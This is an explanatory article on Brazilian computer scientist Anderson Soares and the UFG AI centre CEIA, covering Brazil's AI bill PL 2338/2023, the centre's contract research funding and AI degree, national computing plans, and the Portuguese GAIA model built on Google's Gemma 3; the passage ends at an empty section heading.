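# Anderson Soares on Brazil's AI Regulation Debate and National AI Capacity

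## Anderson Soares and Brazil's AI bill

Anderson da Silva Soares is a Brazilian computer scientist at the Federal University of Goiás (UFG), a public university in Brazil's centre-west. He is a founder of its Centre of Excellence in Artificial Intelligence (CEIA), which does research under contract for companies and public bodies. He often says publicly that Brazil needs trained people, research money, computing power, models that work well in Portuguese, and workable rules to build its own AI systems. Congress has been considering PL 2338/2023, a bill for a general AI law, since 2023. The Senate passed it in December 2024, but two years later the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, had not voted on it.

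### Career and posts

Soares comes from Catalão, in the state of Goiás, and is a professor at UFG. He teaches in its artificial intelligence degree program, which Brasil Escola's *Professor da UFG é o mais influente em Inteligência Artificial do Brasil* describes as the first in the country.

His title at CEIA varies with the source. In 2021 the Goiás newspaper O Popular described him as the centre's head and coordinator, when it had about 250 researchers under contract. Other accounts call him founder, scientific coordinator or director. UFG's management plan for 2025–2029 lists Telma Woerle de Lima Soares as CEIA's director. These titles need not conflict, since someone can found a centre and lead its science without being its director. The difference matters mostly for attribution, because an announcement by CEIA or its director does not necessarily reflect Anderson Soares's own opinion.

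Also in 2021, the science ministry nominated Soares and five other Brazilian researchers for two-year terms in the data governance group of the Global Partnership on AI, an international forum linked to the OECD, the economic organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. The group could recommend good practice but could not make law. Soares told O Popular that its job was to compare how jurisdictions treat data and to find legal instruments that would bring them closer together. He argued that training an AI system takes a great deal of data, and that copyright holders can obstruct its use even where they do not own the data built into a product. He also opposed charging for the use of public data, which in his view would make products that depend on it unviable. The copyright chapter of the AI bill also deals with who may charge for training data.

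In August 2026 the study Pulso 2026/2027 ranked Soares as the most influential Brazilian in AI. Deck and Nexus, two companies of the São Paulo group FBS Holding, produced the study, which covers several areas of the economy. O Popular lists Alexandre Chiavegatto, a professor at the University of São Paulo, and Anderson Rocha, a specialist in forensic computing, among the runners-up. Soares told the newspaper that he was more surprised to come first than to be on the list. What the ranking shows depends on how Deck and Nexus defined and measured influence. A poll of executives would measure reputation in business, while a count of press mentions would measure visibility. Either would be decent evidence that people in Brazil listen to Soares, but weak evidence of the quality of his research or of whether he is right about regulation.

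### What the bill would require

PL 2338/2023 takes a risk-based approach to regulation, which means that the more harm a use of AI could do, the more duties it carries. The same language model (an AI system trained on text to predict and produce text) might tidy up scanned forms in one office and help decide who receives a welfare payment in another. Under a risk-based law, the first office has very little to do, while the second has to test and document its system and explain its decisions. Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024) reports that the Brazilian bill bases the level of risk on a system's impact on human life and fundamental rights, and sets separate rules for each level.

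*Complementação de Voto*, which Senator Eduardo Gomes put before a Senate committee on 28 November 2024, sets out the full draft of the bill and his reasons for accepting or rejecting amendments. Gomes was the bill's rapporteur, the member who writes the report and the text for a vote. He revised the draft on 3 and 5 December, so individual clauses may differ in the version the Senate passed.

The draft exempts private, non-commercial use by individuals, systems built and used only for national defence, and research and development before a system reaches the market. The research exemption does not cover testing in real conditions, where consumer, data protection, environmental and copyright law apply. So a university group could train a model and publish its results without taking on duties under the bill. Contract research is less clear. The draft defines a developer as someone who develops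 a system, directly or by commission, to sell it or use it in a service under their own name. Under this definition, a company that commissions a product from a centre like CEIA and sells it under its own brand would probably carry most of the developer's duties, though it would need the centre's records to fulfil them.

Before releasing or using a system, the developer, distributor or deployer may carry out a preliminary assessment, a simplified self-assessment that places the system in a risk class. Gomes changed this from a legal obligation to a good practice that regulators can count in a company's favour when setting a penalty. In the same document he rejected an amendment to delete the assessment, saying it was important for sorting systems by risk. These two decisions are in some tension, because the duties depend on the risk class, but the company best placed to determine the class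 does not have to do the assessment. The draft partly makes up for this by letting the authorities demand an assessment or reclassify a system themselves. Developers of general-purpose and generative AI still have to do the preliminary assessment.

The draft would prohibit uses of AI that it calls "excessive risk". These include systems meant to induce people to behave in ways that harm health, safety or other fundamental rights, or to exploit their vulnerabilities to that end. The draft would also ban predicting crime from someone's personality or past behaviour, abusive social scoring by the state, autonomous weapons, and systems that make it possible to produce child sexual abuse material. Real-time biometric identification at a distance in public places, such as live face recognition in a street, would be banned with four exceptions. Police could use it in criminal inquiries with a judge's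 prior approval, to search for victims and missing people, to catch someone in the act of a crime punishable by more than two years in prison, and to recapture fugitives or carry out court orders.

Some of these bans are narrower than they look. Because the draft exempts national defence, its ban on autonomous weapons would hardly affect the armed forces. The draft also bans predicting crime from personal traits, but its high-risk list includes investigations in which authorities profile individuals to predict offences. Regulators or courts would have to distinguish the banned uses from the high-risk ones.

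**High-risk uses.** The November list has thirteen entries:

- safety devices in critical infrastructure, such as traffic control, water and electricity
- decisions on admitting students or on their academic progress
- hiring, promotion, dismissal and the monitoring of workers
- access to essential public and private services, including welfare benefits
- the ranking of emergency calls
- help for judges in investigating facts and applying the law
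- driverless vehicles in public spaces
- support for medical diagnosis and procedures
- police analysis of large datasets to find behavioural patterns
- the weighing of evidence and the prediction of offences by investigating authorities
- emotion recognition
- border control
- large-scale content recommendation by internet platforms that aims to maximise the time people spend on them

Several entries on the high-risk list apply only under certain conditions. A diagnostic system, for example, counts only if it poses a relevant risk to a patient's physical or mental integrity. A system that performs a narrow procedural task, or that does not influence a decision, is not high-risk. Regulators would fill in the list and could add to it, after public participation and a regulatory impact analysis.

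**Duties and rights.** Everyone affected by an AI system, whatever its class, would have the right to know that they are dealing with one, to privacy and data protection, and to protection from unlawful discrimination. People affected by high-risk systems could also demand an explanation, contest the result and request human review. The original bill, Senado Federal's *PL 2338/2023* (2023), gave people the right to contest any automated decision with legal effects or a significant impact on their interests, and the right to human participation in decisions, whether or not the system was high-risk. Gomes confined both rights to high-risk systems. His draft also waives the human supervision requirement where supervision is demonstrably impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

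Developers and deployers of high-risk systems would have to keep documentation, test for reliability and safety, and take measures against discriminatory bias. Before release, they would have to complete an algorithmic impact assessment, a study of what the system could do to fundamental rights and how to prevent or reverse the damage. They would have to update the assessment over the system's life, and its conclusions would be public except for trade secrets. Public bodies would also have to stop using a system if they could not remove or substantially reduce the risks identified in the assessment.

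Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a significant potential effect on fundamental rights, would have to document their tests and the remaining risks, and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of free and open-source models would not be exempt, although regulators could simplify or waive duties in some cases.

**Copyright.** Developers would have to disclose which protected works they used in training and pay the rights holders once the system is commercially available. Research and educational institutions, among others, could mine text and data without infringing copyright if they had lawful access and no commercial purpose. A university that trains a Portuguese model purely for research would fit this exception, but one that trains a model for a paying client might not. *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026) reports that the payment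 requirement was still in the bill in November 2026.

Under the bill, the National Data Protection Authority (ANPD) would coordinate a new system of regulators, known as the SIA. Existing sector regulators would write the specific rules for their own fields, and ANPD would regulate where no sector regulator exists. Penalties would start with a warning. Fines could reach R$50 million per infringement or, for private companies, 2% of their group's gross revenue in Brazil in the previous year. Regulators could also publicise the infringement, suspend the system, forbid the use of particular databases, or bar the offender from regulatory sandboxes for up to five years. A company that develops, supplies or uses a banned system would face at least a fine and a suspension of its activities. Public bodies could face most of these penalties, but not fines.

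A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which a new product is tested for a fixed period under relaxed or adapted rules. A start-up could, for example, try a diagnostic tool in a few clinics. Participants would still be liable for any harm to third parties. Small companies, start-ups and public and private research institutions would get priority access, which could make the sandbox useful to university centres. Separately, the SIA would write simplified regimes for projects that build up Brazil's own technological capacity. Gomes presented these measures as a deliberate move away from the European Union's precautionary approach, with fewer checks before release and more after it. How light the law would be in practice depends heavily on the regulators, because the draft leaves much to rules they have yet to write.

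### From the jurists' draft to the Chamber

The bill began with a commission of jurists that the president of the Senate created in 2022, through an act cited in a Senate committee transcript. Senator Rodrigo Pacheco turned the commission's draft into PL 2338/2023. According to Correio Braziliense (2025), the text later incorporated parts of seven other bills. One of them was PL 21/2020, a bill of principles and guidelines for AI that the Chamber had already approved. When the Senate passed PL 2338/2023, it archived PL 21/2020, and the deputies are now revising the Senate's replacement.

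A temporary Senate committee held public hearings and received nearly 200 amendments. Senator Marcos Rogério, the leader of the opposition, asked for a postponement in July 2024, and the committee did not approve the text until 5 December. Rogério had worried that passages on "information integrity", meaning the reliability of information in circulation, would harm freedom of expression. In a deal reached before the vote, Gomes agreed to drop one provision. Senator Randolfe Rodrigues told Brasil de Fato that the bill kept the principle of information integrity.

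The full Senate approved the bill on 10 December 2024 by symbolic vote, which has no individual count. Congresso em Foco's *Senado aprova regulamentação das IAs; texto segue para a Câmara* mentions three senators who spoke against it. The official record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, lists four: Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta. The Senate sent the text to the Chamber on 17 March 2025, and the Chamber set up a special committee for it that year, with the deputy Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur.

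The bill has moved slowly since then. On 9 June 2026 Hugo Motta, the Chamber's president, put off the vote because he wanted talks with the Senate first, according to Lins (2026), *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*. He probably wanted them because the bill goes back to the senators if the deputies change the text. Ribeiro's report was not ready either, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento*. A week later Ribeiro asked for priority for a separate bill on incentives for data centres and, according to Sobreira (2026), *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos*, ruled out adding them to the AI bill. By mid-July the vote had slipped until after the October elections. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*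 (2026) described the delay as a regulatory vacuum for companies. Ribeiro was still rapporteur in late August, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026).

Narrower bills, easily confused with PL 2338/2023, have moved in the meantime. In June 2026 the committee on science, technology and innovation approved a bill on the rights of AI consumers. According to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026), it covers transparency, human review of automated decisions, deletion of data and audits against discrimination, among other things, so it overlaps with PL 2338/2023. At the start of December the Chamber passed a bill on large technology platforms, which now goes to the Senate. Vilanova (2026) explained in *Câmara aprova PL que permite regulação das big techs no Brasil* that this bill is about competition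 and aims to stop platforms from favouring their own products. PL 2338/2023 was still in the Chamber in November, and the press had reported no vote on it by early December 2026.

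## How the UFG centre and degree train people and fund research

UFG opened CEIA in 2019 in partnership with Fapeg, the research foundation of the state of Goiás. In 2020 the centre joined the network of Embrapii, a Brazilian body that splits the cost of industrial research among public funds, companies and accredited research units. CEIA belongs to UFG's Institute of Informatics, which had already been doing contract research for a long time. Embrapii's page on the unit lists HP, Dell, Google, Microsoft and Samsung among the institute's past partners, and says that private companies wholly finance one of its laboratories, Deep Learning Brazil. CEIA's stated mission is to supply and transfer AI technology that makes public and private organisations more competitive.

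### From a client's problem to a working system

A project starts when a company or public body brings CEIA a problem. Telma Soares, the centre's director, told Monteiro (2026), in *Projetos do CEIA-UFG devem transformar R$ 118 milhões em investimentos*, that the researchers meet the client several times to work out what it needs before they develop anything. She also told Borges (2026), in *UFG amplia aposta em inteligência artificial*, that many companies realised they needed AI but then found they first had to digitise their operations and prepare their data.

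The two sides then agree a contract. Embrapii doesn't use calls for proposals with deadlines and review panels for its ordinary projects, though most public research money in the world is awarded that way. It approves each unit's funds in advance, so a company can approach a unit at any time and negotiate with it directly, without Embrapii's involvement. Work begins within 30 to 60 days on average, according to *Apresentação Embrapii* (Stahelin, 2026), a set of slides that an Embrapii adviser showed to a Senate committee in May 2026.

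Embrapii, the company and the research unit share the cost of each project. Embrapii gives a non-repayable grant of up to a third of the cost for a large company, or up to half for one with yearly revenue of R$90 million or less. The company pays its share in cash. The unit can contribute money or, according to another set of Embrapii slides, non-financial resources, which in a university would typically mean staff time and equipment. Across all the projects that Embrapii's units have contracted since 2014, worth R$8.4 billion adjusted for inflation, companies put in 50%, Embrapii 34.5% and the units 15.5%. These are averages for the whole network of 99 units, and CEIA's own split may differ.

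Small firms can get more help from Sebrae, Brazil's support service for small businesses, which covers up to 70% of their share, according to Embrapii (2025). A start-up that owed R$400,000 might pay only R$120,000. Embrapii also pays up to 90% of projects that open new technological routes. To qualify, a project must cost at least R$5 million and bring together at least two units, two companies from different business groups, and one start-up.

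Staff and students do the work, usually over eight months to two years, and the students earn money from it. O Popular's *Primeira turma de inteligência artificial se forma na UFG* reports that the first 15 graduates of the AI degree received R$1.3 million between them in four years. That comes to about R$1,800 a month each, enough for some students to do research instead of taking an unrelated job.

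The technology goes to the client. The best-documented example of a system in regular use is a platform for managing public tenders, which automates the work of finding relevant notices and tracking their deadlines and changes for companies that want to sell to the government. By the centre's account, the platform processed about 1.3 billion notices in 2024, cut operating time by 60% and reduced the need for dedicated staff by 27%. The first figure is hard to take literally, since it equals about six notices for every person in Brazil. It may count repeated readings of the same notice, or single items within one. The two percentages are more plausible, but they come from the developer and would be more informative with a description of how the client's staff worked before.

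Another of CEIA's systems identifies the damaged areas of a car from photographs and estimates the cost of parts and labour to repair it. The system is intended for insurers, loss adjusters and public bodies. Borges reports that Embrapii gave it a prize as the most innovative technology in Brazilian industry.

Besides its ordinary unit, CEIA runs one of Embrapii's ten "competence centres", which do longer-term research in a chosen field. CEIA's competence centre works on immersive technology, such as virtual reality, and has R$80 million in funding. By May 2026, the ten centres together had filed more than 120 intellectual property applications, which can include software registrations as well as patents.

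Most of the projects CEIA contracted in 2026 are still at an early stage, though Telma Soares told Monteiro that some of the centre's research had reached the prototype stage and was close to becoming a product. With the robot maker Synkar, researchers are trying to make robots use less energy without losing performance. With DGS Industrial, they are writing algorithms for a crewless vessel that can navigate and detect obstacles. The Brazilian Navy is expected to use the vessel. The manufacturer WEG wants tools for its factories, and the power companies Enel and Light want to automate office work. One of the most frequent requests is for AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as analyse information.

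### What the growth figures count

CEIA grew from about 250 researchers in 2021 to more than 800 by July 2025, and had raised more than R$400 million by then, O Popular reported. By June 2026 it had raised more than R$500 million, according to *Com foco na IA, governo de Goiás anuncia investimento* (Paulo, 2026). In July *Diretores do CEIA da UFG recebem Ordem do Mérito Anhanguera* (Campos, 2026) put the number of researchers at more than 1,100, and in December Monteiro put it at more than 1,200. "Researcher" is probably a broad term here. A new state programme for CEIA will support more than 130 scholarship holders at a time, including students and software developers as well as people with doctorates.

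In 2026, Campos reported that CEIA had about 90 active projects in July. Borges reported that the centre had carried out more than 300 projects in total since 2019, for 94 companies.

In 2026 CEIA signed 50 contracts worth just over R$118 million in total, an average of about R$2.4 million each. In June, *UFG leva cursos de inteligência artificial para plataforma global da ONU* (Campos, 2026) reported that the centre manages investments of about US$43 million a year. At five reais to the dollar, that would be R$215 million, nearly twice the value of the 2026 contracts. The larger figure may include grants and money from earlier contracts.

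Anderson Soares made the centre's boldest claim in June 2026, when he said that about 70% of Brazil's population uses some technology that CEIA helped to make. In August the centre put the number at more than 152 million people, which is consistent with his figure. But if CEIA builds one small component of a popular delivery app, every user of that app can count towards the total. The claim is therefore good evidence that large consumer companies hire the centre, and much weaker evidence of how much it contributes to their products.

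### The AI degree

Soares told Costa (2025), in *Nota de corte de IA supera a de medicina na UFG*, that before UFG had an AI degree, computer scientists with a master's or a doctorate did innovation projects for companies, so the people who could do this work were few and took a long time to train. UFG discussed an undergraduate degree in 2017 without result, then reached an agreement with Fapeg in 2019 and admitted the first class in 2020. The course lasts four years and has 40 places a year.

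Soares calls the UFG degree the first AI degree at a university in Brazil and Latin America. The Federal University of Paraíba has also offered a degree in data science and artificial intelligence since 2020, so the claim depends partly on what counts as an AI degree. Other universities have followed or plan to, including the Federal University of Paraná and the State University of Londrina. Soares told O Popular in 2025 that many universities had sent delegations because they wanted similar courses.

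The degree combines technical training, applied research and opportunities to start a business. Iwens Sene Júnior, who teaches on the course, said in O Popular's *Mercado e salários altos impulsionam curso de inteligência artificial da UFG* that students also work on real problems from farming, health, industry and finance. Gustavo Pires Fontana, who had the highest entry score in 2025, said in O Popular's *Curso de IA da UFG tem contato com o mercado* (2025) that he chose the degree because of its links with employers. Soares names the course's work with the public and private sectors as one of the main reasons for its popularity in O Popular's *Por que Inteligência Artificial ultrapassou Medicina como curso mais concorrido da UFG*.

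Federal universities admit most students through Sisu, a national system that ranks applicants by their marks in the school-leaving exam. A course's cut-off is the score of the last person admitted, out of 1,000. The AI degree's cut-off was 751.93 in 2020 and 811.01 in 2025, when it passed medicine at UFG (798.15) for the first time, as O Popular's *Graduação em IA supera Medicina pela 1ª vez na UFG* (2025) reported. In 2026 it reached 846.72, the second highest in the country after a medical course in Ceará, according to education ministry data in O Popular's *Curso de Inteligência Artificial da UFG tem 2ª maior nota de corte* (2026). O Popular's earlier report, *Curso de Inteligência Artificial da UFG ultrapassa Medicina* (2026), gave 849.74, but the ministry's figure is safer to use.

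A high cut-off shows that very strong students want to enter, but not how well the course teaches them. With only 40 places, a few hundred good applicants are enough to push it up. Comparisons with medicine are inexact because courses can weight the exam's subjects differently. The degree takes pupils from public schools as well as expensive private ones. In 2026 the cut-off for public-school applicants of any family income was 827.11, about 20 points lower than in open competition.

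Fifteen students in the first class graduated on time in early 2024, and another 17 were due to finish later. Soares, who coordinates the degree, considered this a success. If all 40 places were filled, 38% finished in four years and 80% would finish eventually, which leaves about eight who dropped out or moved to another course. Even if every student finished, three years of graduates would make up only a tenth of CEIA's 1,200 researchers, so the centre has to recruit most of its people from other courses and postgraduate programmes.

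UFG's *Edital Nº 12* describes a shorter course for people who already have a degree, a one-year specialisation in generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). It takes 370 hours, about ten a week, with at least three classes of 100 students over three years. That is more than twice the undergraduate intake over the same period, though the course goes into much less depth.

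Information on where graduates work is mostly anecdotal. Correio Braziliense (2026) quotes an engineer who works remotely and had job offers before finishing the course. O Popular reports that salaries can exceed R$20,000, but this upper figure doesn't show what a typical graduate earns.

### Soares's case for tying research to business

On 17 June 2026 Soares spoke at the opening of the Brasília Summit, which Correio Braziliense organised with the business group Lide. Strickland (2026), in *Professor destaca papel da IA para ampliar competitividade do Brasil*, reports his argument that AI solutions depend on connecting academic research with the real demands of the private sector. He said that companies have the problems and call in a research institute to work on them. He compared AI to earlier technological revolutions, which he said all raised productivity by letting people do more at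 lower cost. He explained the creation of the AI degree by saying that new professions grow out of specialisation, mainly in research and postgraduate study.

CEIA's record supports much of this. A university group that chose its own problems would have had trouble finding 94 companies to use the results, and its students would have worked less with messy commercial data. The contracts also pay for people. But the record does not show that private money alone can support such a centre. Companies pay half the cost of an average Embrapii project, and at a federal university nearly all the rest is public money or public staff time. The state government has added almost R$50 million since 2019, according to the governor, Daniel Vilela, and in June it promised another R$78 million up to 2031.

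Soares acknowledges the public sector's role. In July he and Telma Soares told Campos that CEIA had started by investing heavily in research and training inside UFG and looked for business partners afterwards. They also credited the state government with treating innovation as a serious public policy. This account is more balanced than the one he gave executives a month earlier, and it fits the centre's history better.

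Relying on clients is still risky because contracts last two years at most and constantly have to be replaced. If companies spent less on AI, the centre's income and the students' earnings would soon fall. CEIA is partly protected because its clients come from many industries. It also has foreign partners. Arlindo Galvão, another of its directors, told Campos in June that it was working with Nvidia and Anthropic and was formalising a partnership with Meta.

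Clients also influence which questions the researchers study. A company will pay for a better stock forecast because it keeps the savings. It has much less reason to pay for research that helps everyone, such as why a language model gives false answers or how its safeguards fail. UFG's *Relatório de Projetos de Pesquisa* (2025), a list of the institute's ongoing projects, includes four that Soares coordinates. Three are close to a product: speech synthesis with emotional expression, stock management for retailers, and AI agents that support users of business software. The fourth studies how training settings affect the speed and performance of language models on different graphics processors, which could be useful well beyond one client. None of the four is about safety. The institute as a whole has somewhat more freedom to choose its questions, and another professor there leads a project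 with several universities on computing for environmental conservation.

Embrapii's rules also push research towards the market. Even when Embrapii pays up to 90% of an alliance project, it expects at least one of the units to take the results into a new project closer to the market, according to its *Orientação Operacional Basic Funding Alliance* (2024). At the announcement of the state's new money, Telma Soares said that basic research, at CEIA and everywhere else in the world, happens through public funding. If she is right, Anderson Soares's model needs a second source of money for any work that clients do not want, and that source would have to fund most safety research.

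The other problem is keeping the people UFG trains. Soares told Correio Braziliense that the degree makes hybrid and remote work more likely, which he presented as an advantage. It is one for graduates, but it also means they can work from Goiânia for a company in California. Brazil would then keep them as residents and collect their income tax, while their expertise would go into a foreign product.

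Soares's reply is to improve conditions at home. He and Telma Soares told Campos that a planned innovation and AI district in Goiás would offer students internships, research projects and help with start-ups, so that they would not have to leave the state to reach the top of their careers. Galvão said that CEIA had also brought back more than 15 Brazilian researchers from universities and companies abroad in recent years, and the state's plan includes money for more. Fifteen experienced researchers could make a real difference to a university group, but this figure includes only arrivals. Judging whether Goiás is gaining or losing talent would also require knowing how many of UFG's AI graduates now work for foreign employers, either abroad or remotely from Brazil.

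## Computing power, Portuguese-language models and technological sovereignty

Technological sovereignty is a country's ability to build, run and change the technology it depends on without another country's or company's permission. A country can have it in some layers of an AI system but not others. Suppose a hospital in Goiânia uses AI to look for tumours in scans. It needs chips, a data centre to house them, a base model (a general model that others adapt to particular tasks), training data, and an application that its doctors can use. If the chip maker stopped selling to Brazil, the hospital could keep using the chips it already had. But if the hospital rented its model over the internet from a foreign company, that company could raise the price or end the service at short notice.

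CEIA works mainly on applications. According to Borges, these include software that helps driverless vehicles perceive their surroundings on Brazilian roads, and a system that looks for early signs of bowel disease in video examinations. The centre relies mostly on foreign suppliers for chips and base models.

### CEIA's computers and planned data centre

In 2021 CEIA opened its first AI supercomputer, an Nvidia DGX A100. Fapeg and the state attorney general's office paid the R$1.4 million cost. O Popular said the machine was as powerful as about 100,000 ordinary computers. It is a single server with eight graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once, so the comparison holds at best for the low-precision arithmetic that neural networks use.

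Soares told the newspaper that clients had already booked all the machine's capacity until mid-2023. CEIA had deals ready that depended on it, and before it arrived the centre had signed contracts worth more than its price. One of the first jobs was to automate work on legal texts for the attorney general's office, which was also a funder. The bookings show that the purchase made sense, but they are weak evidence of how much computing power Brazil needs, because one server is easy to fill.

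Soares justified buying the machine by saying that most companies and institutions can't afford such equipment, so CEIA buys it and many of them share it. He also expected it to help train people faster, at a time when the centre's 33 client companies had 262 vacancies. He said that government investment had sustained AI through the decades when only theorists studied it, and he wanted politicians and the public to value science for what it makes possible later. These arguments support public funding and shared access, but they don't require Brazil to make its own chips, and the machine he praised came from an American company.

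In its June 2026 package, Goiás promised CEIA R$78 million until 2031, including R$40 million for an AI data centre and a laboratory for autonomous vehicles. Paulo reports that researchers, public bodies and partner companies will share the equipment, which includes data storage and test platforms for vehicles on land and in the air. The rest of the package covers training, international exchange, start-ups, public education and new AI centres at other universities.

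Those universities could include the State University of Goiás, the Federal University of Catalão and private institutions. CEIA would give them mentoring and time on its computers, but they would have to pay for their own buildings and laboratories, according to Paulo (2026), in *Com suporte do Ceia, UEG e universidades privadas de Goiás poderão ter*. They would not have to buy their own expensive machines, although the poorest may still struggle to take part.

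R$40 million is almost 29 times what the first supercomputer cost, but it would not buy a data centre that is large by international standards. If half of it went on eight-GPU servers at an assumed R$4 million each, including import taxes, CEIA could buy five, with 40 GPUs in total. That would be enough for a university group to adapt many models, but the companies that train the most capable models use tens of thousands of GPUs or more.

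### The federal plan

The Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Plan (PBIA), which the federal government presented in 2024, has a budget of R$23 billion for 2024–2028 (Strickland and Borges, 2026, *Infraestrutura ainda é desafio para soberania digital*). The Goiás package equals about a third of one percent of that amount.

Much of the federal money is credit, so the two sums differ in kind as well as size. In a Senate hearing transcribed in Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2025), Hugo Valadares Siqueira, a director at the science ministry, said that more than R$12 billion would come through the development bank BNDES and the innovation agency Finep, and that the plan included many loans on easy terms. A manufacturer can borrow to automate a factory and repay the loan from what it saves. A university group can rarely do that, so the PBIA offers centres like CEIA much less than its headline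 figure suggests. Siqueira also said that business innovation receives the largest share of the money, and that 74% of the listed actions had started in the first year.

The plan's main item for computing power is a national AI supercomputer. In August 2026 the government chose a science park linked to the Federal University of Rio Grande do Norte as its site. According to Vilela's *RN vai abrigar supercomputador brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial* (2026), the machine will cost just over R$1 billion, paid by the national science fund. That is about 25 times what Goiás has set aside for CEIA's data centre and vehicle laboratory together. The government expects the supercomputer to rank among the world's ten most powerful for AI, but in August it had not yet held the tender. Jornal de Brasília's *Governo anuncia R$ 2,5 bi para IA, com supercomputador no RN* (2026) reports that the same federal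 package included more than R$1.3 billion for advanced computing and chip development.

Other universities are acquiring machines. In October the Federal University of Minas Gerais launched an AI supercomputer called "Soberano", meaning "sovereign", to map Brazil's territory. The project combines environmental data with national defence, according to Siwek (2026) in *UFMG lança supercomputador "Soberano" de IA para mapear território nacional*.

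Chips are the hardest part of AI infrastructure to produce in Brazil. Siqueira told the senators that buyers had to queue for Nvidia's best GPUs and that even a lot of money could not solve the problem quickly. Eight days before the August announcement, the government was considering spending R$2 billion on two supercomputers, one American and one Chinese, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Lula muda planos e deve gastar R$ 2 bi em dois supercomputadores* (2026). Having two rival suppliers would give Brazil some protection if either cut it off, but it would still depend on foreign chips. The government also wants Brazil to join international work on RISC-V, an open standard that lets anyone design a processor without paying for a proprietary architecture. A Brazilian-designed chip would still need a factory able to make advanced chips, and the leading ones are in East Asia.

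In *Supercomputador fortalece soberania brasileira em IA* (Strickland and Borges, 2026), Rafael Franco, who heads the software company Alphacode, says that institutions now have to accept foreign suppliers' prices, rules and availability, and that a supercomputer in Brazil would still give them an alternative. He adds that Brazil would continue to depend on other countries for chips, software, models and cloud services. A separate part of the plan, the "Brazilian Cloud", is meant to reduce dependence on foreign cloud companies through a partnership between the state and private firms.

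Brazil is better placed on data. Romes Heriberto de Araújo, a software engineering professor at the private university centre Uniceplac, told Strickland and Borges that the country had valuable health, census, farming and climate records, but that they were scattered, poorly standardised and held in systems that couldn't exchange them. In 2021 Soares objected to charging for public data. Free access would lower the price, but someone would still have to clean the records and put them in a common format. That work would take years and probably fall to the public sector.

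### GAIA, a Brazilian model on a Google base

GAIA, released in 2025, is a language model for Brazilian Portuguese with 4 billion parameters. CEIA, Google DeepMind, the start-ups Nama and Amadeus AI, and the Brazilian Association of AI built it by training Google's Gemma 3 model further on new text, a method called continued pretraining. The model's documentation page, CEIA-UFG's *Gemma 3 Gaia PT BR 4b it*, lists scientific articles and the Portuguese Wikipedia among the sources of that text.

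Google DeepMind's *Introducing GAIA, a Brazilian Portuguese Gemma 3 model* credits eight people, and Anderson Soares is not among them. It names Celso Camilo and Sávio Teles as the coordinators of CEIA's part. GAIA is evidence of what the centre Soares helped to found can do, but the credit for the model belongs to Camilo, Teles and their colleagues.

The new training text came to about 13 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Google had trained the original 4-billion-parameter model on 4 trillion tokens, according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), so the Portuguese stage added about 0.3% to the total.

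A university can afford this because the training needs little computing, as a rough calculation shows. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so GAIA, with 4 billion parameters and 13 billion training tokens, needed about 3.1 × 10²⁰ operations. The team used three to five Nvidia H100 GPUs at a time. If four of them each performed 400 trillion useful operations per second, the run would have taken a little over two days. Google's original training would have taken the same four GPUs almost two years. The estimate leaves out failed runs and the work of collecting and cleaning the text, which may well have cost more than the computing.

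Further training on plain text tends to weaken a model's ability to follow instructions. The usual remedy is another round of training on example conversations, but the GAIA team avoided it with some arithmetic. Google publishes Gemma 3 in a base version and in a version tuned to follow instructions. Subtracting the first set of parameters from the second leaves the change that the tuning made, and the team added this change to its Portuguese model:

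GAIA = Portuguese-trained base + (Gemma instruction version − Gemma base version)

This solution was cheap, but it means GAIA's ability to hold a conversation comes largely from Google's tuning. GAIA is also under Google's Gemma licence, so Google still sets some of the terms for using it.

CEIA-UFG compared GAIA with the instruction version of Gemma 3 on four sets of multiple-choice questions:

| Test | Gemma 3 4B (% correct) | GAIA (% correct) | Difference (points) |
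|---|---|---|---|
| BlueX, university entrance questions | 66.30 | 65.75 | −0.55 |
| ENEM 2024, the school-leaving exam | 65.56 | 70.00 | +4.44 |
| ENEM, general set | 74.16 | 74.86 | +0.70 |
| OAB, the bar exam | 45.02 | 44.16 | −0.86 |

The average gain is less than one point. CEIA-UFG describes the ENEM 2024 result as a significant improvement, but on the exam's 180 questions the scores would mean 126 correct answers instead of 118, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The bar exam result is more informative, because a national model ought to have an advantage in Brazilian law. Candidates need 50% to pass the multiple-choice stage, and both models fell short. Wikipedia and scientific articles probably contain too little law to help much.

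Exam questions may miss some improvements. The audit court for Goiás's municipalities tried GAIA in a tool that answers questions about documents, and its technology manager, Marcelo de Oliveira, told Google DeepMind that GAIA explained a question's context in more detail than Gemma while staying on topic. This is one user's impression, published by one of GAIA's makers, and a blind comparison of the two models would be a better test.

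A clearer benefit of GAIA is that it is small enough for an audit court to run on an ordinary computer, keeping confidential files in the building. The court then controls both the model and the documents, even if the answers are no better than Gemma's. Gemma 3's 4-billion-parameter version takes up 8 gigabytes of memory, or 2.6 when compressed, and GAIA should need about the same.

Tucano 2 is another recent family of Portuguese models, with 0.5 to 3.7 billion parameters. Its developers work mainly at the University of Bonn, with German public funding. Corrêa, Sen and colleagues (2026) report state-of-the-art results on several Portuguese benchmarks in *Tucano 2 Cool*. GAIA's published scores don't show whether it is better or worse than Tucano 2, because CEIA-UFG compared GAIA only with Gemma, the year before Tucano 2 came out. A fair comparison would give both models the same questions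 in the same format.

The two projects also complicate the idea of a national model. Brazilians led GAIA, but they built it on a model whose training data Google has not released. The Tucano 2 team worked in Germany and published its data, training recipes, logs and source code. A Brazilian university could repeat or change every stage of that work without asking permission. Under the definition of sovereignty used here, that matters more than where the developers were based.

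### Building national models or adapting foreign ones

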